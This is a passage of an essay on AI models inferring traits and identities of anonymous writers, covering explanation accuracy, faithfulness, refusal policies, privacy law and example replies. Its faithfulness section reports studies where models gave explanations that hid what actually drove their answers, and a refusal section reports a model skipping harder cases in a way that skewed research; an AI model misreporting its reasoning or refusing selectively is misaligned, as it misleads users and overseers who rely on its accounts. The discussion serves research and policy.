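The last reason contradicts itself, because the Spanish phrase GPT-4 quoted, *mi primer trabajo*, puts the adjective before the noun, just as English does. Anyone can leave out an "r", so the typo is almost no evidence of the writer's first language.

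But an answer can be right even when the explanation for it is wrong. "Related with" is a clue that the writer speaks Spanish, although GPT-4 explained it badly. When GPT-4 only had to pick a language, it was right about more than 90% of the essays, so many of its faulty explanations probably accompanied correct answers.

### How to check a cue

A reader can check a cue by asking whether the quoted words are in the text, whether the claim about the other language is true, and how often other people write the same thing.

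Searching the text for the quotation takes seconds and would expose the problem with "horizon". Checking the original spelling also helps, because a model may correct a real mistake while copying it.

Checking the claim about the language takes a dictionary, a grammar book or someone who speaks it. Another model can help, but it may repeat the same false rule.

The hardest check is finding out how often other people write the same thing, and explanations usually leave it out. GPT-4 listed one writer's habit of putting a colon before an explanation as a sign of German, even though its own answer described this as correct in English. Native English speakers often do it too. GPT-4 also linked "prooven" to the double vowels in German, but many English speakers pronounce "proven" with the vowel of "moon", so they could make the same mistake. Collections of essays by learners and native speakers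 can show how common such a habit is in each group. Without that comparison, readers may commit the prosecutor's fallacy, which here means confusing the chance that a German speaker would write this way with the chance that someone who writes this way is a German speaker.

An explanation can pass the first two checks and still fail the third. If a model cites the pharmacist's three mistakes as signs of Polish, its quotations and its claims about Polish may all be correct, but the same mistakes would support Czech just as well.

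### True claims and wrong names

Newer models get their facts right much more often, but this doesn't make their conclusions right. Desai and colleagues examined the explanations that four models gave when naming the reviewers of ICML papers: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Opus 5.5. They had Argon pick out claims about the outside world and check them with Google Search. Argon found support for 95.9% of the 5,414 claims it could assess.

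Yet these models named the right reviewer for only 5% to 49% of the ICML reviews. Most of the names they gave were wrong, even though nearly all the checked claims were true.

The 95.9% figure also covers only a small part of what the models wrote. Argon found 8,448 outside claims among 107,645 observations, or fewer than one for every two explanations. Most observations were descriptions of the review itself or speculation about the reviewer. Argon was checking some of its own claims and may have been too lenient. The check did not include Fable 5.2, the most accurate model.

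A true claim can fail to justify naming someone because it also fits other people. Suppose a model names a researcher as the author of a review because the review discusses a statistical method that the researcher has published on. If 50 of the 3,342 reviewers have published on that method, this narrows the list of candidates a lot. But if those 50 all fit the review equally well, each has only a 2% chance of being its author.

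A better explanation also gives reasons why other candidates are less likely. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer of a paper in *Nature Sustainability*, with 27% confidence. The reviewer described themselves as "primarily a wellbeing researcher" and made a specialist point about economic growth and happiness. Fable reasoned that this point narrowed the candidates to a few specialists, and that British spelling and slightly non-native phrasing ruled out most of those. A reader could check each step by looking at who else works on the subject.

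A model's claims can also be true but support a different conclusion from the one it draws. Desai and colleagues asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text, and Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a date in the text showed the text was older than language models. When it used this argument on people's texts that an AI had written up or reworded, its accuracy about who wrote the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. The dates were in the texts, but they could not show whether an AI had changed the wording later.

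The type of reason a model gives does provide some evidence of whether its answer is right. Desai and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol label the topics in Fable's explanations for 5,000 ICML reviews. Fable was more often right when it mentioned references to earlier research or the reviewer's technical reasoning. It was more often wrong when it commented on the review's structure, such as its layout or rating fields (a correlation of −0.36), and when it described the reviewer only as "a researcher" or "anonymous".

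Fable probably makes such remarks when it finds nothing more distinctive. If so, a generic explanation is a reason to doubt the name it gives. The correlations are only weak to moderate, though, so a detailed explanation doesn't prove that the name is right. Nobody seems to have done a similar analysis for guesses about native language.

### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. It can be true without being faithful. A model might guess that a writer's native language is Italian because the writer mentions espresso, then justify the guess with a real grammatical error that played no part in it. Uluslu and colleagues warn that a model's explanation of such a guess may not reflect how the model made it.

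In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong. Their explanations gave other reasons for choosing (A) and almost never mentioned the pattern.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues later traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it said it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school. That method also gives the correct answer, but the model had not used it.

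Tests that only change the input can't reveal this much. Uluslu and colleagues point out that many studies of faithfulness really measure self-consistency, which is whether a model's answers fit its instructions, its earlier statements and its behaviour on similar texts. Their experiment shows that false signatures changed the models' answers, but it doesn't show how the models processed the signatures.

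Changing the text is a good way to test whether a stated reason was necessary. Desai and colleagues replaced every year in 190 dated documents with 2026 and asked the models again whether a person or an AI had supplied the ideas and the prose. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on either question, no more than when they reread the unchanged documents. So the dates Opus cited rarely decided its answer, perhaps because other clues were enough. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 of its verdicts about ideas, 29 of them to "AI", so the dates did affect its answers.

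Users can apply the same test to a stylistic cue in the pharmacy comment. If changing "related with" to "related to" leaves a model's answer and confidence the same, the model did not need the phrase. It may still have used it, because the missing articles alone might be enough to produce the same answer.

Asking for the explanation again is a weaker test, because a model can cite the same evidence each time just from reading the same text, whether or not that evidence explains its answer. Desai and colleagues compared explanations from repeated runs on the same texts, using a score on which 1 means complete agreement. Argon's explanations scored 0.94 for the evidence cited but 0.79 for the factor named as decisive. Opus's scored 0.93 and 0.73. The lower agreement about the decisive factor suggests that the models sometimes pick it after reaching their answer, although how they reach the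 answer may also vary between runs.

Even an unfaithful explanation can be worth requesting, because writing it may improve the answer. When Desai and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol for explanations, it became over 10 points more accurate at recognising human ideas in AI-written prose.

### Long explanations and trust

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2025) showed people models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. When the answers came with the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

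Steyvers and colleagues then changed the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence. People became better at judging how accurate the models were and at telling right answers from wrong ones. So the wording can help readers, but only if the model's internal confidence is informative, which is doubtful for many guesses about a writer's traits.

People can also be overconfident without seeing a model's explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people used retrieved passages, a model's explanation or both to judge whether claims were true. Their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong. People who saw only explanations were less confident than those who saw only retrieved passages, whether they were right or wrong.

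Neither study tested profiling, where readers may be easier to mislead. Someone who doesn't speak Telugu can't tell whether a claim about Telugu grammar is true, and ten such claims look more convincing than two. A model's fluent criticism of its own reasoning is no better a sign of accuracy, as Lee found with DeepSeek V4 in a study of exam answers.

### The ransom note

Forensic linguists also have to explain their conclusions, and the "devil strip" kidnapping shows how strong a single cue can be. The kidnapping took place in Illinois in the 1970s, according to Michigan Public (2025). Roger Shuy's main clue passes all three checks: the phrase was in the note, the *Dictionary of American Regional English* links it to the Akron area, and people elsewhere rarely use it. It was especially informative because the note turned up in another state, whereas in Akron it would hardly have narrowed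 the list of suspects.

Shuy's inference that an educated writer was faking the bad spelling was less certain. It relied partly on the claim, reported by PBS, that less educated people don't usually make mistakes like "kops" and "dautter". Roemling and Grieve call this type of evidence tricky and credit the regional phrase with solving the case.

The police already had a list of suspects, so Shuy's profile only had to pick out one of them. One suspect fitted the profile and later confessed, which confirmed it independently. But one success can't show how often such profiles are right. This case is famous because the profile worked, and linguists have less reason to retell the failures. A writer who fakes spelling mistakes could also borrow a regional phrase to mislead the police.

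### The Sony hackers

In November 2014, hackers stole data from Sony Pictures and left threats in odd English. The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December, as DW reported in *FBI formally accuses N. Korea of hacking Sony* (2014). Days later, the security company Taia Global published a language analysis that pointed to Russian speakers instead. The company's chief scientist, Shlomo Argamon, had earlier studied how to profile students from their essays.

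According to a *New York Times* story reprinted in the Deccan Herald, Argamon's team found 20 phrases that English speakers would not normally use, and linguists then translated them word for word into four languages. Fifteen seemed to be literal translations from Russian and nine from Korean, so at least four fitted both. None fitted Mandarin or German. Of five grammatical mistakes, three would have been correct in Russian and one in Korean.

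These counts may be accurate, but they are weak evidence. The team considered only four languages and had fewer than 2,000 words of text. Matching a phrase to Russian doesn't show how often Korean speakers write something similar. Slate (2015) added that the messages probably had several authors, that some may not have come from the hackers, and that the analysis ignored places where the writers had used articles correctly.

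Language Log's *Sony hacker language*, an earlier discussion of the messages, shows how easily people can explain the same words in different ways. One message said that coming events were "called by the greed of Sony", which a native Korean speaker recognised as a literal translation of a Korean expression for "brought on by". Another reader said that Indian writers often make the same kinds of mistakes as the hackers. HotAir's *New theory on Sony attack emerges, pointing to Russian hackers* (2014) lists the "called by" phrase among those that Taia Global compared with the four languages.

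Argamon's view also changed. In that discussion, he first suspected a fluent English writer who was imitating Korean mistakes, then said that machine translation was also a good explanation. He was cautious about the Russian result too, telling NPR that a strong conclusion would take much more analysis. Taia Global was less cautious in the title of its report, which, according to Slate, included the phrase "establishing nationality".

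In September 2018, the United States charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over the attack. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* says that investigators traced connected email and social media accounts, shared malware code and North Korean internet addresses. This evidence is much more specific than 20 oddly worded phrases. If the phrases were five times as likely to come from a Russian speaker as from a Korean speaker, but the other evidence favoured Korean speakers by 100 to 1, the combined odds would still favour Korean speakers by 20 to 1.

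The charges don't prove that the language analysis was wrong, because no court has tested them at trial and a Russian speaker could have written messages for North Korean hackers. The case does show that a careful list of matches can point away from the best-supported explanation, but not how often this happens. A similar conflict exists over the WannaCry ransomware. CIO Africa reports that analysts at the company Flashpoint linked it to China, while US prosecutors attribute it to the same North Korean group.

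### Language reports in asylum cases

Governments also use language analysis to check where asylum seekers come from. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v MN and KY* (2014), the UK Supreme Court considered reports by Sprakab, a Swedish company whose analysts listen to recordings of speech. The two claimants said they were from Somalia, but the reports linked their speech to Kenya.

The court ruled against the government. It accepted that such reports can be evidence, but said tribunals must examine the expertise and reasoning behind each one. It also objected that the analysts had gone beyond language and judged how much the claimants knew about the places they said they came from. The reports had not shown that the analysts were qualified to do this.

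Chatbots often mix evidence from a writer's language with evidence from the content. A model may call its answer a linguistic analysis when it relies partly on what the writer says about food, schools or trams. Readers need to separate the two because claims about grammar and claims about life in Kraków require different checks.

The judgment concerned how tribunals should treat the reports, not where the claimants were from, so it doesn't show that the analysts were wrong. It also dealt with recorded speech, which includes accent, while anonymous text does not. But the demand for demonstrated expertise applies at least as strongly to a model, which can write a confident paragraph about Somali or Polish even when there is no record of how often its explanations are correct.

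## When should a model decline to profile a writer?

A model has reason to decline if the evidence is too weak to support an answer, or if the answer may do harm even when it is right. Both reasons apply if someone asks who wrote the pharmacy comment. No model could reliably work out the author's name from 32 words, and if one did get it right, the pharmacist could lose their job.

A model may have reason to decline because it has too little evidence or because its answer could hurt someone, and often only one of these reasons applies. It may have almost no evidence about whether an anonymous eighteenth-century pamphleteer came from Kent or Sussex, but a wrong guess hurts nobody. It may be nearly certain which Reddit user wrote a post about leaving a violent partner, but correctly naming that user could put them in danger. Desai and colleagues list whistleblowers, activists and survivors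 of abuse among the people whose safety depends on anonymity.

### Better calibration makes exposure easier

Good calibration normally makes a model safer to use, because readers know which answers to ignore. When the answer is a person's name, good calibration also helps anyone who wants to expose a writer.

In Desai and colleagues' study, Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer in about 27 of every 100 answers on recent public texts. Someone who acted only on the 25 answers with a stated confidence of at least 25% would wrongly accuse just 3 people, but would still expose about 22 of the 27 writers.

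If a name has a probability p of being right, the expected harm of giving it is

H = p × w + (1 − p) × b

Here w is the harm to the writer if the name is right, and b is the harm to a bystander if it is wrong. When w is larger than b, the expected harm rises as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose the pharmacist would lose a job, which counts as 10, while a wrongly suspected colleague would have an unpleasant meeting, which counts as 2. The expected harm is 3.6 if the name is 20% likely to be right and 9.2 if it is 90% likely to be right.

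Naming the wrong person can do more harm than naming the right one. For example, someone wrongly accused of sending threats may suffer more than a correctly identified critic. In such cases, better accuracy reduces the expected harm, and weak evidence is the main reason to decline.

If naming a writer would cause harm, the model has to withhold the name. Giving the name without a confidence percentage would still expose writers, and it would lead to more false accusations.

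If a model answers "I can't tell" when it doesn't recognise a writer and "I'd rather not say" when it does, the refusal reveals that it recognised the writer. A model that declines to protect privacy should therefore decline whether or not it recognises the writer.

### Who is asking, and why

When a blogger pastes in their own draft to see whether a model recognises them, naming them is useful and mostly harmless, because the answer would expose no one else. But anyone can type "I wrote this", including someone trying to identify another writer.

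A teacher usually knows who wrote an essay and can ask about the student's first language. Explaining how English articles work will help the student more than guessing at their background.

The age of the work matters more than the profession of the person asking. Scholars of old disputed works rarely put anyone at risk. James Madison had been dead for more than a century when Mosteller and Wallace attributed the disputed *Federalist* papers to him. But a scholar who wants to unmask a living novelist who chose a pseudonym, such as Elena Ferrante, is making a request much closer to the hospital manager's.

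Most people would accept a fraud investigator's reason for profiling a writer, and the investigator may have payment records or login addresses to check the profile against. A wrong name could still make an innocent person a suspect. Investigators can often get account details through a court, which has safeguards that a chatbot lacks. A model could therefore discuss the features of the text and leave naming the writer to the court process.

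If a hospital manager asks a model to profile an anonymous writer and wants to act against that person, the model should decline, however sure it is. Withholding only the name may not protect the writer. If only one person in the hospital's pharmacy is a native Polish speaker, "probably Polish" identifies them almost as well as a name would. A trait is safer to reveal when many of the possible writers share it, but the model usually doesn't know how many do.

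### What writers expect

People who post anonymously are often poor judges of what their words reveal. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people in the United States short artificial comments that each revealed one of eight attributes, such as age or occupation. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each attribute. They recognised the revealed attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. Their success rate ranged from 67% for location to 21% for occupation.

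Participants averaged 0.58 on a second score, which also gave credit for recognising what a comment did not reveal. Wang and colleagues compare this with 0.40 for random answers. But rating every attribute "very unlikely" would have scored 0.50, so participants did only slightly better than someone could without reading the comments.

Participants also tried to reword the comments to hide the attribute, and succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT. They mostly changed the phrasing but left the revealing fact in place. One participant deleted "career-wise" but kept "MBA", while another hid the business degree by replacing "MBA" with "my degree".

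After learning what a model could infer from four comments, 44% of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four, and 28% were not at all concerned about any. Participants had not written the comments and were asked about typing them into a chatbot, so people might worry more about a stranger profiling something they had posted themselves. Regardless of how concerned people are, posting a comment is not informed consent to everything a model can infer from it.

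The privacy theory of contextual integrity holds that information should flow in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it, so public information can still be private in some sense. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to study AI systems that compile profiles of named people. The pharmacist was telling other health workers about a stock problem. If a model tells the manager where the pharmacist probably comes from, it gives new information to a new recipient for a new purpose, even though every word of the comment was public.

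Chen and colleagues also analysed the reaction to a social media post about AI search tools that had gathered information on students. The post drew 2,159 comments, and many commenters felt violated and helpless. People who comment on such a post are probably more worried than the general public, and the students were not anonymous writers, so this is only indirect evidence about profiling unsigned text.

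In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between traits that people disclose on purpose and traits that readers can infer from scattered cues. The pharmacist's complaint makes no sense without the pharmacy, but it doesn't need the walk along the river. Their software tries to keep the first kind of detail and blur the second. On one collection of Reddit-style texts, it cut a model's success at inferring personal attributes from 65% to 35% while keeping most of the original wording.

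### Refuse, answer or judge by context?

A rule against ever naming the author of an unsigned text would be simple and would prevent false accusations, and nobody could get round it by lying about who they are. But the writers it is meant to protect would lose an easy test, because they could no longer paste in a draft to see whether a model recognises them. They could still ask how familiar the model is with their name or username, which predicts their exposure fairly well.

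Critics of such a rule can also object that people will switch to a model that answers. For now, this objection is weaker than it looks, because the open-weight model that Desai and colleagues tested was much worse at naming authors than the best closed models. The objection will get stronger if open-weight models catch up.

Refusing all profiling would be much harder to justify than a narrower refusal. It would mean not telling a language learner which of their mistakes come from their first language, or not telling a reader whether the spelling "colour" rules out an American.

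At the other extreme, a model could always answer and add caveats. This approach treats users as adults and is honest about uncertainty, and most questions about writers are harmless. But a caveat only warns the reader that the answer may be wrong, so it doesn't protect a writer the model has named correctly.

Judging each request by its context would let a model help the blogger and refuse the manager, but the model has only what the user types to go on. The manager can claim to be the author, a scholar or a police officer, and advice on which claims work would soon spread. The model might then identify a writer for someone who lied and refuse an honest user.

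Some context is harder to fake. The text may show that it is recent, that its author is hiding, or that it criticises someone with power over the author. The type of answer matters too, since a name is harder to retract than "probably not American".

The best policy is probably a fixed rule for naming writers and case-by-case judgement for describing their traits. If the author of an unsigned text may be alive and wants to stay anonymous, a model would decline to name them, whatever reason the user gives. It would answer questions about a writer's language or region unless the text or the request suggested that someone could be harmed. The model would refuse some honest people, but most of them have another way to find out what they need, while an exposed writer can't become anonymous again.

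### How often models refuse

Current models seldom decline to name an author. In Desai and colleagues' study, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models, but on fewer than 2% of documents. Fable gave no name for 6.9% of documents and Opus for 6.0%, figures that include replies that the author was "anonymous", which mostly cited a lack of evidence. Only 50 of Fable's 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person. The prompt discouraged refusals by telling models to give their best answer even when unsure.

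In some cases there may have been no human style to recognise. About half of the replies that named nobody for a journal review described the review as written by AI or with its help. Pangram, an AI-text detector, gave the same result for 93% of those reviews.

The same model can answer far less often in one product than in another. Fable gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when used through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when used through the developer interface.

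Desai and colleagues ran Fable on 500 Reddit comments by both routes. They switched off the tools in Claude Code and replaced its standing instructions with their own. They used both the study's detailed prompt and a short question about which user wrote the comment. Writers familiar to Fable made up a larger share of the sample than of the full set. The table shows the number of replies of each type, excluding a few blocked requests.

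| Prompt | Route | Right name | Wrong name | Refused | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Developer interface | 181 | 299 | 16 | 2 |
| Detailed | Claude Code | 145 | 146 | 199 | 9 |
| Short | Developer interface | 157 | 139 | 77 | 126 |
| Short | Claude Code | 22 | 12 | 443 | 23 |

With the detailed prompt, using Claude Code cut wrong names by about half but right names by only a fifth, so the extra refusals protected bystanders much more than writers. With the short question, Claude Code gave few names of either kind.

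Fable's stated reasons also had more to do with bystanders than with the writer. In the 443 refusals in the last row, it mentioned the harm of naming the wrong person 422 times, privacy six times and anonymity twice. It raised the writer's interests more often for journal reviews. With the detailed prompt in Claude Code, it mentioned the reviewer's anonymity in 135 of its 268 refusals.

These explanations may not reflect what caused the refusals. But if Fable refuses mainly to avoid mistakes, later versions may refuse less as they become more accurate, which is when writers will most need protection.

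It is unclear why the route mattered so much. A writer who sees a refusal in one product can't assume that the same model would refuse in another.

### Selective refusals in research

Refusing can mislead people who use a model's answers in bulk, even though it can look like the safe choice. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) studied this in *Who Gets Counted?*, using names instead of texts. They asked models to infer the race of 19,998 voters in North Carolina, where voters state their race when they register.

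Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, labelled only about half of the voters in the four main categories. It refused outright for 21% and answered "Unknown" for most of the others it left unlabelled. Its labels were right 89.3% of the time, compared with 78.5% for pyethnicity, a conventional tool that labelled everyone. Haiku's accuracy was higher mostly because it skipped the harder names. Pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time on the voters Haiku labelled, and 94.1% of the time on its own most confident half.

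The missing labels also distorted comparisons between groups, because older Black voters were more likely than others to go unlabeled. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but the gap was about 10.3 years when calculated from Haiku's labels.

This distortion can occur even if every label is correct. Suppose a group has 50 people aged 30 and 50 aged 60, so its average age is 45. If a model labels all the younger people but only ten of the older ones, the average age of the people it labels is 35.

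Pipal and colleagues found that replacing a model's refusals with another tool's labels removed the error caused by selective refusal, but not the error caused by wrong labels. In their trials, every prompt that reduced refusals also made the labels less accurate. A researcher who profiles thousands of forum posts could also get skewed results if a model declines more often for fluent writers or for posts on sensitive subjects. The researcher should at least report how many answers are missing and check whether the writers the model declined to profile differ from the rest.

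### Developers' rules

OpenAI's public rules give its models grounds both for declining to profile a writer and for agreeing to. In October 2026 the company reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the values. Honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, which covers weak evidence. Minimising harm means considering the foreseeable consequences, and care means attending to the circumstances of everyone affected, which should include the writer of a pasted comment, who has no part in the conversation. But the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which favours giving users what they ask for.

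OpenAI's previous *Model Spec* (2025) included a commitment to protecting people's privacy "in their interactions with AI", which fits users better than strangers whose comments they paste in. However, it also told models not to reveal private or sensitive information about people, even if available online, and said that what counts as private depends partly on context.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the approach to privacy has probably not changed much. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

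According to *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025), OpenAI also takes steps to keep websites that mainly collect personal information out of its training data. This may keep out home addresses, but it does little to protect the anonymity of someone whose own posts and articles are in the data.

The company set more specific rules for GPT-4o, an earlier model that could listen to speech. The model's 2024 system card, a safety report, describes training it to refuse "ungrounded inference", meaning guesses about traits that a recording can't establish, such as a speaker's intelligence or religion. The model was supposed to give hedged answers about accent and nationality, which a voice can plausibly reveal. It was also supposed to refuse to identify people by their voices, but it was allowed to name Abraham Lincoln as the source of a famous line that someone else read aloud. A similar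 rule for text would let a model name the source of a published quotation but not identify a private person by their writing style.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. The constitution it published in January 2026 lists individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among many values for Claude to weigh against one another. The company's usage policy, revised in 2025, also forbids customers from violating privacy laws or collecting private information without permission. Neither approach guarantees consistent behaviour, as the difference between Claude Code and the developer interface shows.

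### Inferred traits in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about any identifiable living person, including, in some cases, traits that someone else has inferred. A comment may fall outside the law if nobody could realistically trace its author. As models get better at naming authors, more anonymous writing could come under the law's protection.

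The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, health, interests or location. Inferring the pharmacist's home region could easily qualify. The GDPR exempts people acting for purely personal reasons, but a hospital whose manager did the profiling on its behalf would need a legal basis for it.

Organisations must also keep personal data accurate and take reasonable steps to correct or erase mistakes. Recording someone as a "native Polish speaker" in a staff file based on a 60% guess could break this rule. Recording that a model guessed Polish would at least be accurate, though storing the guess might be unlawful for other reasons.

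In 2025 the privacy group noyb used the accuracy rule in a complaint against OpenAI on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children. The group argued that a general notice about possible mistakes did not excuse the false statement. If regulators agree, caveats may not be enough when a model names the wrong author.

Stricter rules cover "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. Organisations may process these only under an exception, such as explicit consent. First language, age and gender are not on the list, but first language can indicate ethnic origin.

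The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these categories broadly. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required certain officials to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published parts of these declarations online. The declarations could include the name of a spouse or partner, and readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. The court held that publishing data that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait counts as processing special-category data.

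In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so even a wrong guess about someone's ethnic origin can fall under the strict rules. The rules exempt data that people have clearly made public themselves, but the pharmacist published a complaint about stock, not a statement about ethnic origin. No ruling seems to have decided whether a guess based on missing articles and a wrong preposition "reveals" ethnic origin.

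## What should a good answer say?

Most questions about an anonymous writer have a useful answer that fits in a few sentences. It should deal with seven points, roughly in this order:

1. Whether to answer. The model has to settle this first, because even a partial answer can expose someone. If it declines in order to protect the writer, it should leave out everything below, including the percentage.
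2. The broadest claim the text supports. "A first language without articles" is far more likely to be right than "Russian". If the user asked something narrower, the model should add that the text doesn't settle it.
3. A probability or a range. A range is better when the figure depends mostly on something nobody has checked, such as who posts on the site. Models tend to round, and Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of chat models' stated confidences about lifespans were multiples of 5%. That rarely matters near 70%, but an answer at 95% should be wrong five times as often as one at 99%.
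4. The assumed population. By Bayes' rule, the same text supports different probabilities on different websites. Readers can correct a percentage only if they know which writers the model had in mind.
5. The one or two cues that carry the most weight. A longer list is harder to check and may add more trust than evidence.
6. The main alternative. This shows readers what the evidence can't rule out, and it may also restrain the model. People become less overconfident when they consider why they might be wrong. Michael and colleagues suggest that the same could work for models, though they did not test it.
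7. What would change the estimate. Forensic experts do this too. In its 2015 guideline for evaluative reporting, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) tells them to warn that new background information may require a new conclusion.

The three cases below and all the numbers in the replies are invented. The numbers illustrate how a model could reach an answer.

### "Is this a Russian troll?"

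A reader of a British newspaper's website pastes in this 60-word comment and asks whether a Russian troll wrote it:

> Government promises cheaper electricity every year and every year bill is higher. I read plan and it has no word about price. Minister says we must wait for new power station, but they closed old station before anybody built replacement. Who made this decision? In my opinion people should see contract before election, not after. Journalist should ask about it.

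A poor reply would be:

> I'm 85% confident that this is a Russian troll. The missing articles are consistent with a native Russian speaker, and attacking the government before an election is a typical tactic.

Missing articles are evidence about the writer's first language. They don't show whether the writer is sincere, and plenty of sincere people complain about their electricity bills. A better reply would be:

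> I can't tell from this comment whether the writer is a troll. Their first language probably has no articles (about 90%), because they leave out "the" or "a" about ten times in 60 words. I'd put Russian at only about 10%, because Polish, Ukrainian and Chinese also have no articles and I'm assuming a British news site with few Russian speakers. If one commenter in 20 speaks Russian, I'd put it at about 50%. The account's history would be better evidence of whether the writer is a troll, especially if other accounts post the same text.

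These percentages come from imagining 100,000 people who comment on the site.

| First language | Commenters | Share who would leave out this many articles | Comments like this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90,000 | 0.01% | 9 |
| Russian | 500 | 5% | 25 |
| Other Slavic languages without articles | 2,500 | 5% | 125 |
| Other languages without articles | 3,000 | 3% | 90 |
| Other languages with articles | 4,000 | 0.2% | 8 |

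Of the 257 comments like this one, 240 (93%) come from people whose first language has no articles. The reply gives a rounded-down figure because the rates are guesses. Russian speakers wrote 25 of the 257, or 10%. If the site had 5,000 Russian speakers and correspondingly fewer English speakers, Russian speakers would have written 250 of about 482 such comments, or 52%.

### A learner's own essay

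A learner pastes in a practice essay of 300 words and asks what it reveals about them. Nobody else is at risk, so the model should answer. The essay contains the phrases "Is important to practise" and "I assist to evening classes". A poor reply would be:

> You are a native Spanish speaker (95%). Your essay shows many typical Spanish patterns in its word order, vocabulary and punctuation.

This may be right, but the learner already knows their first language and gets nothing they could correct. A better reply would be:

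> A reader could probably tell that English isn't your first language. I'd guess a Romance language (about 90%), most likely Spanish (about 60%). "Is important to practise" needs "it" at the start, and "assist to classes" should be "attend classes". Portuguese and Italian speakers make the same mistakes, so I chose Spanish mainly because I assume more learners speak it. If you corrected those two phrases, I'd be much less sure. You also mention your twin sister and your job in a bakery, which someone who knows you might recognise.

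The reply assumes that of every ten learners who write both phrases, six speak Spanish, two Portuguese, one Italian and one some other language. French speakers might also write "assist to", because of *assister à*, but French requires a subject in "it is important", so they are less likely to drop "it". The two phrases don't help separate Spanish from Italian, so if the same essay came from a language school in Milan, the model should answer "Italian".

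### The author of a hostile review

A researcher pastes in an anonymous review that calls their paper "careless" and demands the reviewer's name. A poor reply would be:

> I can't be certain, but this reads like Professor A (40%). If not, it's probably someone from the same research group.

If the model is well calibrated, answers like this expose the reviewer two times in five and accuse the wrong person three times in five. The second sentence adds to the harm by spreading suspicion over a whole group. A better reply would be:

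> I don't identify anonymous reviewers, whether or not I have a guess. I can help you respond to the review. The objection to your sample size needs an answer, and you can ignore the word "careless". If you think the reviewer broke the rules, the editor knows who they are and can look into it.

This reply contains no percentage, cue or alternative, because any of these would hint at the writer's identity. It also gives the researcher a way to complain without knowing the writer's name.

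### How readers take confident wording

People seldom ask a chatbot for a percentage, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out, and words such as "probably" read more naturally. But readers interpret such words differently. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches hedges to probabilities using a meta-analysis of 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". The meta-analysis reports averages, and a particular reader's interpretation may be far from them.

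Models also hedged too little and used hedging words inconsistently in studies reviewed by *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026). Numbers alone don't solve this. In one of those studies, models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of how good the explanations were. But a number is easier to compare with a track record than a word like "probably" is.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied how people respond to confident wording. They recruited three groups of 45 bilingual people, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in each language, with only the start of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer.

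The researchers had separately measured how often GPT-4o was wrong on exam questions when it used strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure". Multiplying that error rate by the rate at which readers rely on strongly worded answers estimates how often a reader would rely on a wrong answer that sounds certain.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strong wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
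| GPT-4o was wrong when it used strong wording | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Estimated reliance on wrong answers | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The last row is based on the assumption that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. This was unavoidable because nobody saw the answers in the experiment, but real readers would notice that some wrong answers are absurd. GPT-4o is also an old model, and answering trivia questions differs from profiling writers.

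GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the extra hedging did little to protect readers. The same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is so common in Japanese that it carries less information.

People also tend to trust plain statements even more than emphatic ones. Readers may therefore trust "The writer is Polish" more than "I'm certain the writer is Polish", so leaving out the confidence level is not neutral. In every language, the safest format is probably a confidence word with a number beside it, although Rathi and colleagues did not test numbers.

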